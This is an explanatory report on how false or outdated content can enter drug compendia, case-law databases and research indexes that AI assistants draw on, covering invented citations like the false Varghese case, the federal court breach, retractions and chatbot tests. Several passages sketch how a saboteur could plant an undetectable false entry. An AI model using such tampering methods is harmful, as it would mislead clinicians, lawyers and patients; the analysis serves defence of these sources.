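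As with Practice Fusion's opioid alert, the people accused had permission to write the entries or supply the figures for them, so comparing files would have revealed nothing.

The case was about prices, and nobody alleged that the companies had changed a dose or a warning. A false dose could be harder to trace than a false price. Insurers had records of every payment and a financial reason to review them. If a compendium listed a slightly high dose of a blood thinner, a few more patients might bleed, but they would be in different hospitals, and many would have other reasons to bleed. Their doctors could easily blame the illness or the drug's known risks.

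### When honest references disagree

One way to look for a false entry is to check what other compendia list for the same drugs, but compendia often disagree even when nobody has tampered with them.

Shareef and colleagues used Micromedex, Lexicomp (the older name for Lexidrug) and the free site Drugs.com to check 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates for drug interactions. All the patients were taking anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. Together the three references listed 1,143 interacting pairs of drugs. Only 107 pairs, or 9%, appeared in all three, and 70% appeared in just one.

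Even for the 107 shared pairs, the three references gave the same severity only 39 times. Micromedex rated 65 of the pairs as major, while Lexicomp rated 17 that way. The team also calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. For severity, it was 0.16. Some of the differences would change what a doctor does:

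| Drugs taken together | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin and dabigatran | Major: avoid | Minor: no action | Minor: no action |
| Amiodarone and clopidogrel | Major: avoid | Minor: no action | Moderate: monitor |
| Spironolactone and valsartan | Moderate: monitor | Major: monitor | Major: monitor closely |
| Carbamazepine and rivaroxaban | Major: avoid | Major: avoid | Major: avoid |

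The study covered one hospital and did not examine whether patients came to harm, so it cannot show which reference was right. The researchers also had to translate each publisher's terms into a common scale, which may have created some of the disagreement. But other comparisons have found a similar lack of overlap. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (2024) compared three databases used in Switzerland and found that 13% of 2,496 interactions appeared in all of them. In *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (2022), 78% of 121,351 pairs appeared in only one of the three references.

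Fung and colleagues found more reassuring results for the most dangerous combinations. They compared First Databank, Micromedex and Multum, which together listed 8.6 million pairs of specific drug products. Only 5% of the pairs were in all three, but the severity ratings matched more often than they differed, especially for combinations that patients should never take. Each compendium also covered at least 99.8% of the alerts from a federal list of highly significant interactions. The gaps are therefore mostly among less serious or less certain interactions, where editors must decide how much evidence justifies a warning. Publishers also update at different times and have no shared definition of "major" or "moderate".

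This limits what comparing references can catch. Suppose someone with access to Micromedex changed the rating for atorvastatin and dabigatran from "major: avoid" to "minor: no action". All three references in the table would then agree, and the false entry would look more trustworthy than the real one had. A deleted warning could be just as hard to notice. In the hospital study, 133 pairs appeared only in Micromedex, and if one were deleted, the other two references would not show that it was missing.

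A pharmacist who noticed a difference between compendia would probably attribute it to editorial judgement, and would usually be right. Reporting every such difference would overwhelm the publisher with complaints about entries its editors had chosen deliberately. Comparison works much better for drug combinations on which all the compendia agree. If one of them stopped warning about carbamazepine with rivaroxaban, the omission would stand out.

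The studies compared drug interactions. Doses may be easier to check, because a dose for an approved use can be compared with the official label on Drugs@FDA. Unapproved uses have no such label, and two careful editors can read the same small trials and recommend different doses. A false dose within that range would look like another editor's recommendation.

Comparing a compendium with its own previous edition would reveal any of these changes, whatever other publishers list. The comparison would also show all the honest updates since that edition, so the reviewer would need to know who made each change and on what evidence. A hospital that receives only the finished data may not have that information.

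Users of an assistant that relies on a single compendium also don't see the disagreement. A doctor who asked UpToDate Expert AI about atorvastatin and dabigatran would presumably get Lexidrug's rating with a genuine citation, but wouldn't learn that another major reference had advised against combining the two drugs.

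## Who can write to case-law databases

A case-law database should only reproduce what a court has written, whereas the publisher of a drug compendium decides what goes into each entry. The same decision also usually appears in several collections, so a false version should be easier to spot than a false compendium entry. But judges sometimes copy false material from the parties into their decisions, and courts often change a decision after releasing it.

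### From the judge to the assistant

A judge, a law clerk or sometimes an intern writes the first draft of a decision. In some courts, one side's lawyer drafts an order for the judge to sign. Court staff then post the finished text to the docket, the running list of everything filed in the case. US federal courts keep their dockets in CM/ECF, and the public reads them through PACER, a paid website. The parties' briefs, motions and exhibits also go into CM/ECF.

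Federal clerks mark official opinions and orders when they upload them. Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free collection CourtListener, downloads the marked documents from trial and bankruptcy courts every night. The mark matters because legal AI assistants usually retrieve opinions and not the rest of the docket. An invented case cited in a brief can sit on the docket for years without reaching them, unless a judge repeats the citation in an opinion.

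Publishers copy the opinion and add their own material. LexisNexis' *Case Law & Shepard's Editorial Process* (2013) sets out the process in 29 steps. Lexis received new cases from the courts every 15 minutes and loaded them within hours. Its editors then corrected spelling, formatting and citations. For a substantive correction, they needed approval from the court or its reporter of decisions, the official who prepares opinions for publication. Other editors summarized each decision and recorded how it affected earlier ones.

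Some of those steps may have changed since 2013, but Lexis still publishes decisions before editing them. Its copy of *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia appeals opinion, begins with a notice that this is the first available text and that editors have not reviewed it.

Hall's *The Westlaw editorial process for case law* describes a similar process at Westlaw, where one team added about 2,300 subject codes to 250 cases on a typical day. Thomson Reuters now advertises in *Westlaw Advantage* that hundreds of full-time lawyers review and update Westlaw's case law and statutes daily.

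Both publishers also add headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a decision. According to Hunter's Query, a law library blog, Lexis takes the wording from the opinion, while West's editors write their own. Software could therefore check a Lexis headnote by searching for its words in the opinion, but checking a West headnote takes a lawyer because its wording is supposed to differ from the opinion's.

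| Text | Who writes it | Who might stop a false version |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and orders | Judges and their staff, and sometimes a party's lawyer | The judge before release; the parties or a higher court afterwards |
| Headnotes, summaries and case histories | The publisher's editors | The publisher's reviewers |
| Briefs, motions and exhibits | Any party to the case | The other side and the judge, after filing |
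| Docket entries | Court staff and lawyers who file electronically | The clerk's office |

Lexis's reviewers audited a sample of the editors' work at five points. Sampling is a good way to find an editor who often makes mistakes, but it would probably miss a single false headnote. If reviewers read one headnote in fifty, for example, a false one would have a 98% chance of going unread.

### The invented case that both databases published

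The false Varghese decision entered Westlaw and Lexis through a genuine court document, the sanctions order that Judge Castel of the federal trial court in Manhattan issued in *Mata v. Avianca* on 22 June 2023. ChatGPT had made up the decision, which appeared in the order's appendix as a 2018 ruling of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Castel's court did decide a real *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* in 2008, but that case is unrelated.

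Both publishers took in the appendix along with the opinion and linked its citations, even though they referred to other invented cases. The judge's watermark is obvious to anyone looking at the PDF, but text-extraction software can easily lose it or separate it from the text it covers.

Checking the file against the court's copy would not have revealed the mistake, because Castel had issued exactly that document. The mistake was treating everything in a judge's file as the judge's own statement of the law.

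To fix this, the publishers added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image, which people can still read but ordinary text search will not find. This seems to have worked. UNC Law Library reports that by June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 by Westlaw's, but only one had cited the false Varghese. That was a federal appeals court, which mentioned it as an example of the danger while disciplining another lawyer. Neither database links the citation.

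### Warnings on decisions that mention invented cases

Judges now write about invented cases so often that both publishers have a standard procedure. The publishers leave the false citation in the opinion because it is part of the official record, but they try not to link it to anything. They also put a warning at the top of the opinion.

In June 2026, Westlaw was warning readers that a document discussed unverified citations that were probably generated by a party's or lawyer's AI tools and were "not attributable to the Court". Lexis was introducing a shorter notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. It also planned a button that would take readers to the first suspect citation and show whether the problem was an invented case, an invented name attached to a real citation, or a false quotation or holding attributed to a real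 case.

On 5 June 2026, the number of decisions with a warning was as follows:

| Database | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

At least 92 decisions with a warning on Lexis therefore had none on Westlaw, although some may not be on Westlaw at all. A public tracker kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases at the start of that month, about 720 from federal courts and 340 from state courts. The databases fell much further short of the tracker's count for state cases than for federal ones. Some of the gap may come from different counting criteria and from state rulings that the publishers do not carry.

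Linking still goes wrong sometimes. A case citation normally gives a volume, the name of a series and a page, and software creates the link by looking up what is on that page. If a chatbot invents a case but gives it a volume and page that exist, the link can lead to a real but unrelated decision. UNC Law Library found that this had occasionally happened in both databases. Lexis's new system should prevent it by blocking links from suspect citations.

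A person who opens the decision will probably notice the warning at the top. An assistant may miss it, because it often retrieves a passage from the middle of a document. On Westlaw, the warning can also take a day or two to appear after the decision does. Filtering out decisions with a warning is difficult too, because the wording can change. When Westlaw changed its wording in spring 2026, the UNC librarian found out only because an automatic search for the old wording stopped working. Lexis's new wording was not yet searchable when the librarian wrote about it. A developer who relied on either phrase could have lost the filter without noticing.

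The warnings also depend on someone catching the false citation. If a judge unknowingly relies on an invented case, the publisher has no obvious reason to add a warning.

### When the court makes the mistake

In the Georgia case, a woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce. She said her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before notifying her of the case by publication (a printed notice instead of delivered papers). The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had cited both in an earlier filing and appeared to have drafted the order.

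The wife pointed this out on appeal. The lawyer's reply did not address the point and cited 15 cases, seven of them invented and four real but irrelevant. The lawyer used one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. On 30 June 2025, the appeals court threw out the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed. Watkins wrote that the irregularities suggested the use of generative AI, but made no finding about who or what had put the invented cases into the order.

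A party to a case can sometimes get false law into a document signed by a judge, without access to the court's systems. The other side has the strongest reason to check the citations, but checking takes time and often requires a subscription. Decisions not in the printed law reports often have only a number assigned by Westlaw, such as "2022 WL 4637582", and someone without Westlaw cannot tell whether the number is real. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* notes that most of the latest filings with fabricated citations on Charlotin's tracker included at least one in this format.

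On the day of the Georgia ruling, a federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion reported that judges in three earlier cases had denied motions to dismiss, when they had actually granted them. It also attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. For instance, it quoted *Dang v. Amarin Corp.* as calling executives' behaviour "classic evidence of scienter" (knowledge of wrongdoing). That decision discusses scienter but does not contain those words, according to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes*.

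CorMedix's lawyers listed the errors in a letter on 22 July 2025, and the judge, Julien Neals, withdrew the opinion the next day. In his order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion "After Lawyers Complained That [It] Contained … Made-Up Quotes* (2025) reproduces, he stated only that the court had entered the opinion in error, and told the clerk to remove it from the docket. By then, shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited the opinion in support of their case. The defence lawyers in that case had also noticed the errors. Neals filed a corrected version on 19 August, according to Konnath's *NJ Judge Files Corrected Version Of Error-Filled Opinion* (2025).

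In October, after questions from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. The court had then mistakenly released an early draft before the usual reviews and citation checks. The clerk's office keeps a copy of the draft, but the public can no longer see it on the docket. A footnote in the final opinion mentions the withdrawn draft.

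Checking only that the cited cases existed would have been unlikely to catch the errors, because Neals's draft did not seem to include any invented cases. Someone had to open each case and look for the quotation or check the outcome. A careful saboteur might choose errors much like the three reversed outcomes, since "denied" looks as plausible as "granted" in a summary of an old case. It took 22 days for the letter to reach Neals, even though both sides had lawyers and a strong reason to check every line.

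Another federal judge, Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew a faulty ruling on the same day as Neals did. The ruling referred to parties who were not in the lawsuit, nonexistent statements by four people, and wording that was not in the state law at issue. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the state's lawyers asked the court to put both versions on the docket so that the record would be complete.

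Removing a bad opinion protects people who might cite it, but makes it harder to trace its copies. There is no public account of what Westlaw and Lexis displayed for the New Jersey opinion between 30 June and 23 July, or of how quickly they changed it afterwards. Neals's letter covers only the court's docket. If the publishers followed their usual routine, they probably had copies within hours or days. The Outlook shareholders could have found the opinion on Westlaw, Lexis or PACER. Any assistant with its own index would have needed its copy deleted separately.

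More is known about the Georgia case, but only about the appeal. The Lexis copy of the appeals opinion carries the notice that editors had not yet reviewed the text, and an appendix lists the invented cases, clearly labelled as fictitious. The trial judge's order is less likely to have reached an assistant, because the main case-law databases carry few orders from state trial courts.

### Free collections and their contributors

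CourtListener holds more than nine million decisions from over two thousand courts. Its software copies new decisions from court websites, and some courts publish on it directly. It also includes older decisions from books that Harvard's law library digitised. Harvard's data ends in 2018, so the nonprofit that runs CourtListener is now scanning thousands of later volumes to fill the gap, according to *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (Palin, 2026).

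CourtListener has fewer editors than Westlaw or Lexis and relies more on software. Free Law Project says people and machine learning have made over a million corrections to the collection. Scanned text needs correcting because software can easily misread a worn "3" as an "8", but each correction can also introduce an error. CourtListener also provides the original files from court websites, so users can check its text against them. Access is free, which matters to someone who suspects a false citation and has no Westlaw account.

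Members of the public can contribute to a different part of the site, the RECAP Archive, which holds federal dockets and filings. About 30,000 people use a browser extension that sends the archive a copy of whatever they buy on PACER. Free Law Project does not let people upload PDFs by hand. Its *Can I contribute PDFs I bought on PACER* lists authenticity as the first reason: "how do we know you haven't tampered with a document?"

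The RECAP extension makes tampering harder but cannot rule it out, because the copy still comes from the user's computer. The nonprofit once had to block people who were also running a joke extension that changed "Trump" to "Drumpf" on every web page, because RECAP was sending the altered PACER pages to the archive. The changes to the court records were unintentional and easy to see. If the joke extension had changed dates by a day, the errors might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

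An older page of questions and answers, Free Law Project's *RECAP Project*, frankly told users that they could not know whether documents in the archive were genuine. Federal courts did not put digital signatures on them, so the nonprofit had no foolproof way to detect a forgery. It knew of none since the project began in 2009. (The current page, Free Law Project's *RECAP Extension*, no longer includes the question.)

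A forged brief in the archive would do limited harm to an assistant that searched only opinions. Opinions come mostly from the courts or from printed volumes, and an ordinary user cannot add one. Searching whole dockets would be riskier, and would also expose the assistant to every false claim in the parties' genuine filings.

### The break-in at the federal courts

Free Law Project advised anyone who needed a guarantee to buy the document from PACER. But hackers have had access to the system behind PACER, apparently for years.

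The federal judiciary confirmed on 7 August 2025 that its case management system had suffered "recent escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature". It did not say when they happened or how extensive they were, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (2025). CPO Magazine's *Sweeping Security Breach Hits a Federal Court Filing System* reports that an anonymous source told Politico, which first reported the breach, that about a dozen court dockets were illegally altered as a result. The judiciary has not publicly confirmed the alterations.

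Other reporting describes theft. *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (Bloomberg News, 2025), which draws on part of a report on the breach seen by its reporters, describes how the hackers used stolen login details and a weakness in an outdated server. They searched specifically for sealed records, which judges had ordered the courts to keep secret. Two people familiar with the matter said investigators had found evidence of a Russian state-sponsored group. The article does not mention altered records, but this is weak evidence against the claim because an investigation into stolen secrets might not have looked closely at public documents.

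Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that the judiciary faced a different decision about keeping the system online if intruders could change records as well as read them. In *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)* (2025), he doubted that defenders could easily detect such changes, given how deeply the hackers had got in. Each court can also customise its own copy of the software, which makes it harder for the administrative office to secure them all.

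The courts' first measures mostly protected secrecy. Some courts told lawyers to file sealed documents on paper. In September 2025, more than 20 trial courts issued orders that allowed electronic filing of sealed documents but blocked electronic viewing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). These measures make it harder to steal a sealed indictment but do little to stop someone from changing the text of a public opinion. By May 2025, the courts had begun to introduce multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login and helps with both problems.

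Senator Ron Wyden asked for an independent, public review of the 2025 breach and an earlier one in 2020. Court Watch (2025) reported that the courts' administrative office sidestepped the request and pointed to its plans for a new system. Bloomberg Government's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026) reported that the judiciary said in March 2026 it had moved those plans up by two to three years, and that six trial courts were due to test parts of the system that year. Coverage of the project in 2026 has included no official finding on the dozen dockets.

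A separate attack in October 2026 disrupted the service that sends notices for the federal bankruptcy courts. Its contractor, BAE Systems, said that nobody had extracted data and that no other systems were affected (Greig, 2026, *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion*).

Even if the claim about the dockets is true, it does not follow that any assistant gave a false answer. A docket entry might record that a party filed a motion on 3 May or that a reply is due on the 24th. Changing the entry could make a lawyer miss a deadline, but it would not change the court's opinion. If an intruder changed an old opinion in the court's system, the copies at Westlaw, Lexis and CourtListener would stay the same, as would any that the lawyers on both sides had saved.

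An intruder would have more success by changing an opinion before the publishers copied it, since they would then all copy the same false text. The judge and the parties would be most likely to notice. They would certainly react if the winner had changed, but might miss a small change to the description of an earlier case. An intruder could also replace an opinion later and hope that the publishers would treat the new file as a correction from the court, since courts routinely issue corrections.

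### When courts revise their opinions

The US Supreme Court first releases an opinion as a "slip opinion", with a notice that it may still change. The final version can take years to appear. Richard Lazarus, a Harvard law professor, complained in the ABA Journal that the justices had made substantive changes without meaningful notice, up to five years after an opinion was first released. Lower courts might already have relied on the earlier wording.

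Most corrections are trivial, but one in 2014 was important. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in a case about air pollution, had stated the opposite of the position the Environmental Protection Agency took in an earlier case. Lawyers and reporters noticed, and the court put a corrected file on its website without announcing the change. Justia's *EME Homer and the Problem with the U.S. Supreme Court's Electronic Publishing* (2014) argued that telling the publishers about corrections was no longer enough, because journalists and ordinary citizens were reading opinions on the court's own site.

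Since March 2023, the U.S. Supreme Court has permanently noted revisions in the final versions of its opinions, going back to the term that began in October 2021, according to *SCOTUS transparency / Judge Tatel's memoir* (2024). Other courts have their own practices. In Kansas, for example, the printed volumes have the final text, and readers can struggle to see what has changed unless the court also releases a matching electronic copy.

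Publishers handle courts' revisions to released opinions in different ways. Lexis's 2013 process included watching for corrections, adding them to the database and checking whether the summary and headnotes also needed to change. Some database owners do not try to detect revisions at all, according to *Judges Revising Opinions after Their Release*. CourtListener can keep both versions of an opinion, which Free Law Project (2014) admitted could be confusing, while many other systems silently removed the old one. Keeping both lets a researcher see what changed, but an assistant may retrieve the outdated version unless the index shows which one is current.

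Two databases can therefore have slightly different texts of the same decision even if nobody has tampered with either. Publishers also correct spelling and citations, so a simple comparison would turn up many harmless differences.

Agreement between databases is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. For federal courts below the Supreme Court and the highest courts of 27 states, the official text is, with very few exceptions, the one in Thomson Reuters's printed volumes. *Open and Timely Access to Final, Official, Citable U.S. Caselaw* (2024) reports that competitors have to either buy the books and extract the text or license it from the company, as Lexis does. An error in the official volumes could therefore spread to Lexis, much as First Databank's inflated prices spread to Medi-Span. In Illinois, by contrast, the appellate courts have authenticated their decisions online since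 2016, so publishers can take the final text directly from the court.

Elsewhere, a curator who finds "granted" in one copy and "denied" in another may have to ask the clerk whether the court made the change. If only one copy is left, the curator would not know to ask.

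## How retracted research and overruled decisions are removed

When a journal retracts a paper or a higher court overrules a decision, the old text usually stays available unchanged, and everyone who keeps a copy has to record its new status separately. Journals publish a formal retraction notice, but American courts have no equivalent for an overruled decision. They decide a new case, and publishers work out which older decisions it has undermined.

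### From the journal to the databases

A retraction notice is a short, separate publication in which a journal names the paper and usually gives a reason. The news can then spread in several ways:

1. The publisher marks its own copies of the paper and links them to the notice.
2. The publisher registers the retraction with Crossref, a nonprofit that keeps records of research publications and their permanent identifiers (DOIs).
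3. The National Library of Medicine labels the paper as retracted in PubMed, its index of biomedical research.
4. Staff add the paper to the Retraction Watch database, which a news site on scientific misconduct started and Crossref acquired in 2023.
5. Review authors, guideline panels and AI developers compare these lists with the papers they use.

Publishers do not always watermark retracted papers. Bakker, Boughton and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis*, cite a review by Chauvin and colleagues in which only 39% of retracted papers in emergency medicine had a watermark. A curator who copied one of the other PDFs would have had no watermark to show that the paper was retracted.

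Most retractions used to go unregistered with Crossref. LSE's *Making retraction data freely accessible* (2023) reports that Crossref had records of about 14,000 retractions, while the Retraction Watch database listed 43,000. Crossref had stopped charging publishers to register retractions in 2020, so cost alone does not explain the gap. Crossref's acquisition of the Retraction Watch database filled much of it, but Crossref still asks publishers to register retractions themselves. In 2026, users of Crossref's forum reported that retracted articles from two publishers had no update in their Crossref records. They also asked whether Elsevier had mistakenly marked 18 articles as retracted.

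Databases can differ on which publications they list as retracted, even when they receive the same information. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science, and found disagreement on 21% of the publications that at least one of them listed as retracted. Scopus lacked the retraction mark for 32% of the listed publications it covered, Crossref for 7% and Web of Science for 4%. Some of the disagreement came from confusion about what to mark. Of 201 items the team checked by hand, 59 were retraction notices rather than retracted papers. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extended the comparison to 11 databases and 85,392 items, and again found low agreement.

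Like mismatched drug labels, missing marks are so common that a deliberate deletion would raise little suspicion. A librarian who noticed a missing mark would probably assume the database had never received the notice.

NISO, the US standards body for libraries and publishers, tried to make the process more consistent. Its *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) recommends that publishers put "RETRACTED:" before the paper's title, including the colon, so that software can distinguish a retracted paper from one that uses the word in another sense, such as a paper about retracted teeth. Publishers should also watermark the PDF, add a running header with the retraction date, link the paper and the retraction notice to each other, and make the notice free to read. They should send the retraction information in machine-readable form to the databases that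 received the original paper, and those databases should display it and pass it on.

The running header could be especially useful when an AI assistant retrieves only part of a paper. But developers commonly strip headers when they extract text, because a repeated line that interrupts sentences makes a passage harder to read. An assistant that relied on the title alone would also need to keep the title attached to every passage.

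The NISO standard is voluntary, so publishers and databases can ignore any part of it. The standard does not cover ordinary corrections, though NISO suggests that its minimum requirements may be useful for them. If a journal discovered that a table listed 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg, it would probably publish a correction and leave the paper in place. A knowledge base that checked only for retractions would keep the wrong dose.

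### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Bakker and colleagues report an average of nearly 33 months between a paper's publication and its retraction, and other researchers can use the paper throughout that period. They often combine its results with those of similar trials in a meta-analysis, which produces one overall estimate of a treatment's effect. Most systematic reviews of treatments include several meta-analyses, one for each outcome.

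*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports VITALITY, the largest study of what happens next. The researchers found 1,330 retracted trials in the Retraction Watch database and searched for every review that had cited them. Of these trials, 312 had been used in the calculations of 847 systematic reviews. About 38% of those reviews came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials, so the reviewers could have known about the retraction.

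The team reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses, then removed the retracted trials and calculated each result again:

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The result became statistically significant or stopped being so | 16.0% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |
| The direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| Both direction and significance changed | 3.9% |

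Small meta-analyses changed most, because each trial in them counts for more. In 5% of the affected meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial.

Xu and colleagues then searched for guidelines that had used evidence from 68 reviews with substantially changed results. In each of these reviews, the result had reversed direction and was statistically significant before the change, after it, or both. They found 157 guideline documents, issued by bodies including the World Health Organization and the NCCN, whose cancer treatment algorithms OpenEvidence has digitised. The search covered only documents in English and could not find every guideline, so the true number may be higher.

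For example, a 2014 review combined four trials, one of them now retracted, and found no clear difference between the fertility drugs letrozole and clomiphene in the number of mature follicles (the sacs that release eggs). With the retracted trial excluded, women on letrozole had slightly more. A 2019 Canadian guideline used the review and advised against offering letrozole's class of drugs alone to couples with unexplained infertility. That advice may still be right, because more follicles do not necessarily mean more births.

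A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery cited a review that favoured granisetron over droperidol. Removing the retracted trials left only 3 of the 19, which showed no clear difference between the drugs. The guideline had not used that comparison, so this result did not affect it. However, it described the safety of such drugs as well established, and journals had retracted all eight trials in the review that compared dizziness on droperidol and on a placebo.

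### What critics said about VITALITY

In The BMJ's *Rapid responses* (2025), Na He and two other hospital pharmacists in Beijing pointed out that a guideline can cite a distorted review without making a distorted recommendation, because panels also consider other evidence, side effects and what patients want. They added that a changed result should count for more if it concerns survival than if it concerns a minor symptom. The droperidol example supports their first point, so 157 is better understood as the number of documents that need checking than as the number with bad advice.

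A researcher in women's health wrote that some loss of statistical significance is expected when trials are removed from a meta-analysis. Less data makes any estimate less certain, even if the missing trials were sound. The researcher found the reversals and the large changes in effect size more worrying. A useful comparison would be to remove sound trials of the same size and see how often the results changed.

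A smaller study found somewhat milder effects. According to CRESS, a French research centre, Graña Possamai and colleagues (2025) recalculated 166 meta-analyses from 50 reviews in leading general medical journals. Statistical significance changed in 11% of the meta-analyses, and 96% of the new estimates stayed within the original margin of uncertainty. But in 14% of the reviews, the correction would have changed the medical meaning of a finding in the abstract.

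Other critics thought VITALITY understated the problem, because journals never retract most unreliable trials. In July 2019, Alison Avenell and two colleagues reported serious concerns about 172 trials from one research group to all the journals involved. More than five years later, journals had retracted only 22 of the 157 trials that the team could track in a citation database. Reviews, guidelines and consensus statements had cited those 22 trials 289 times and the 135 unretracted ones 1,989 times.

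Public warnings don't necessarily stop researchers from citing a paper. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes a preprint on 172 papers from one researcher's clinical trials, which found that citations to them did not slow after the concerns became public. Citations also fall slowly after a formal retraction, by 6.9% a year according to a letter in BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions*.

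An AI developer could remove every retracted trial from a knowledge base and still keep the guidelines that relied on those trials, because the guidelines have no retraction notices of their own. Finding these guidelines requires a list of the reviews that used each trial and the guidelines that used each review. The VITALITY team and 60 student volunteers spent months compiling a list roughly like this.

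### Telling the authors

One solution is to alert the people who cited a retracted trial. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*. They found 88 reviews and guidelines that cited as evidence one or more of 27 retracted trials on osteoporosis and neurology, all from one research group, without mentioning the retraction. They judged that the findings of 45 of the 88 were likely to change without the retracted trials, in most cases substantially.

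Two of the publications were corrected before the emails went out. For the other 86, the team randomly chose whether to alert the contact author or up to three authors, and whether to include the journal's editor. Anyone who did not reply got up to two reminders. Emailing up to three authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, but including the editor made little difference. Neither approach led to more corrections. A year after the emails, the authors or journals had corrected only 9 publications.

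This trial is the source of a figure that often appears in articles about retractions. Bakker and colleagues cite Avenell and colleagues for the finding that 89% of the alerted reviews remained uncorrected after a year. That is consistent with the trial's count of 77 out of 86 publications (89.5%), but the 86 included guidelines as well as reviews, and all cited the work of a single research group. Every group in the trial received some kind of alert, so the figure does not show how many corrections the emails caused.

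The count of nine corrections may overstate the response. The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers* (2023) breaks them down into one retraction and eight warnings. Only four of the nine announcements had a direct link to the affected paper, so a reader who opened one of the other papers could miss the announcement. Some authors replied that their publication was too old, that they had no time to redo the analysis, or that one trial would not change the overall result.

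Cochrane no longer leaves the handling of retracted studies entirely to review authors. In 2025, it began using Retraction Watch data to mark retracted studies in CENTRAL, its register of clinical trials. In June 2026, it extended the checks to its published reviews, according to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* (2026). Just under 1% of its 9,500 reviews had retracted papers in their analyses. Cochrane now plans to add a warning to each affected review as soon as it finds one, then ask the review's authors to work out whether the conclusions change.

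The older process was much slower. In December 2023, an automated tool flagged four retracted papers in a Cochrane review of antioxidants for fertility problems. Cochrane added a note a year later. By March 2026, when the review team reported their full assessment, journals had retracted seven of the included studies and issued warnings about two more. The team will leave out all nine in the next update. In another review, they found that removing four retracted studies did not change the overall findings, and Cochrane published a note explaining this.

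OpenEvidence gets Cochrane's reviews through its agreement with Wiley. A new warning on a review will help OpenEvidence's users only if the company replaces its old copy and the retriever selects the passage with the warning, or if the software attaches the warning to every passage from that review.

### What assistants do with retracted papers

Labenbacher and colleagues tested nine free assistants on 15 retracted papers: the 10 most cited and the 5 most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025. One was Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which started the modern scare about autism and the MMR vaccine.

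For each retracted paper, the researchers gave the assistant keywords and asked for an overview of the topic and a list of relevant articles. They then asked it to summarize the paper and say whether a journal had retracted it, and why. They asked each assistant all five questions twice.

| Assistant | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in overviews or lists without a warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repetition (of 75) |
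|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The last three are research tools. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several such tools rely on fixed databases that do not regularly synchronise with PubMed or other sources of retraction notices. That would explain why assistants with broader web access did better, but the study did not test this.

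OpenEvidence did poorly at recognising retractions and could respond about only some of the papers. The researchers used its July 2025 version, which predates the agreements with Wiley and Springer Nature.

Fifteen papers are too few to rank the assistants precisely. ChatGPT 5 and Claude differed by one paper. ChatGPT 4 also chose the keywords, which may have given it an advantage. Famous retractions are probably easier to identify than most, because news reports and other papers discuss them. An assistant could identify the retraction of Wakefield's paper from its training data but miss that of an obscure drug trial.

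Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, so they seem to have relied partly on his reputation.

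In the other test, Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 30 times to evaluate each of 217 retracted or publicly questioned papers. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retraction or the concerns.

These tests all used versions from 2025 or earlier, and the companies have released new ones since. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of those checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

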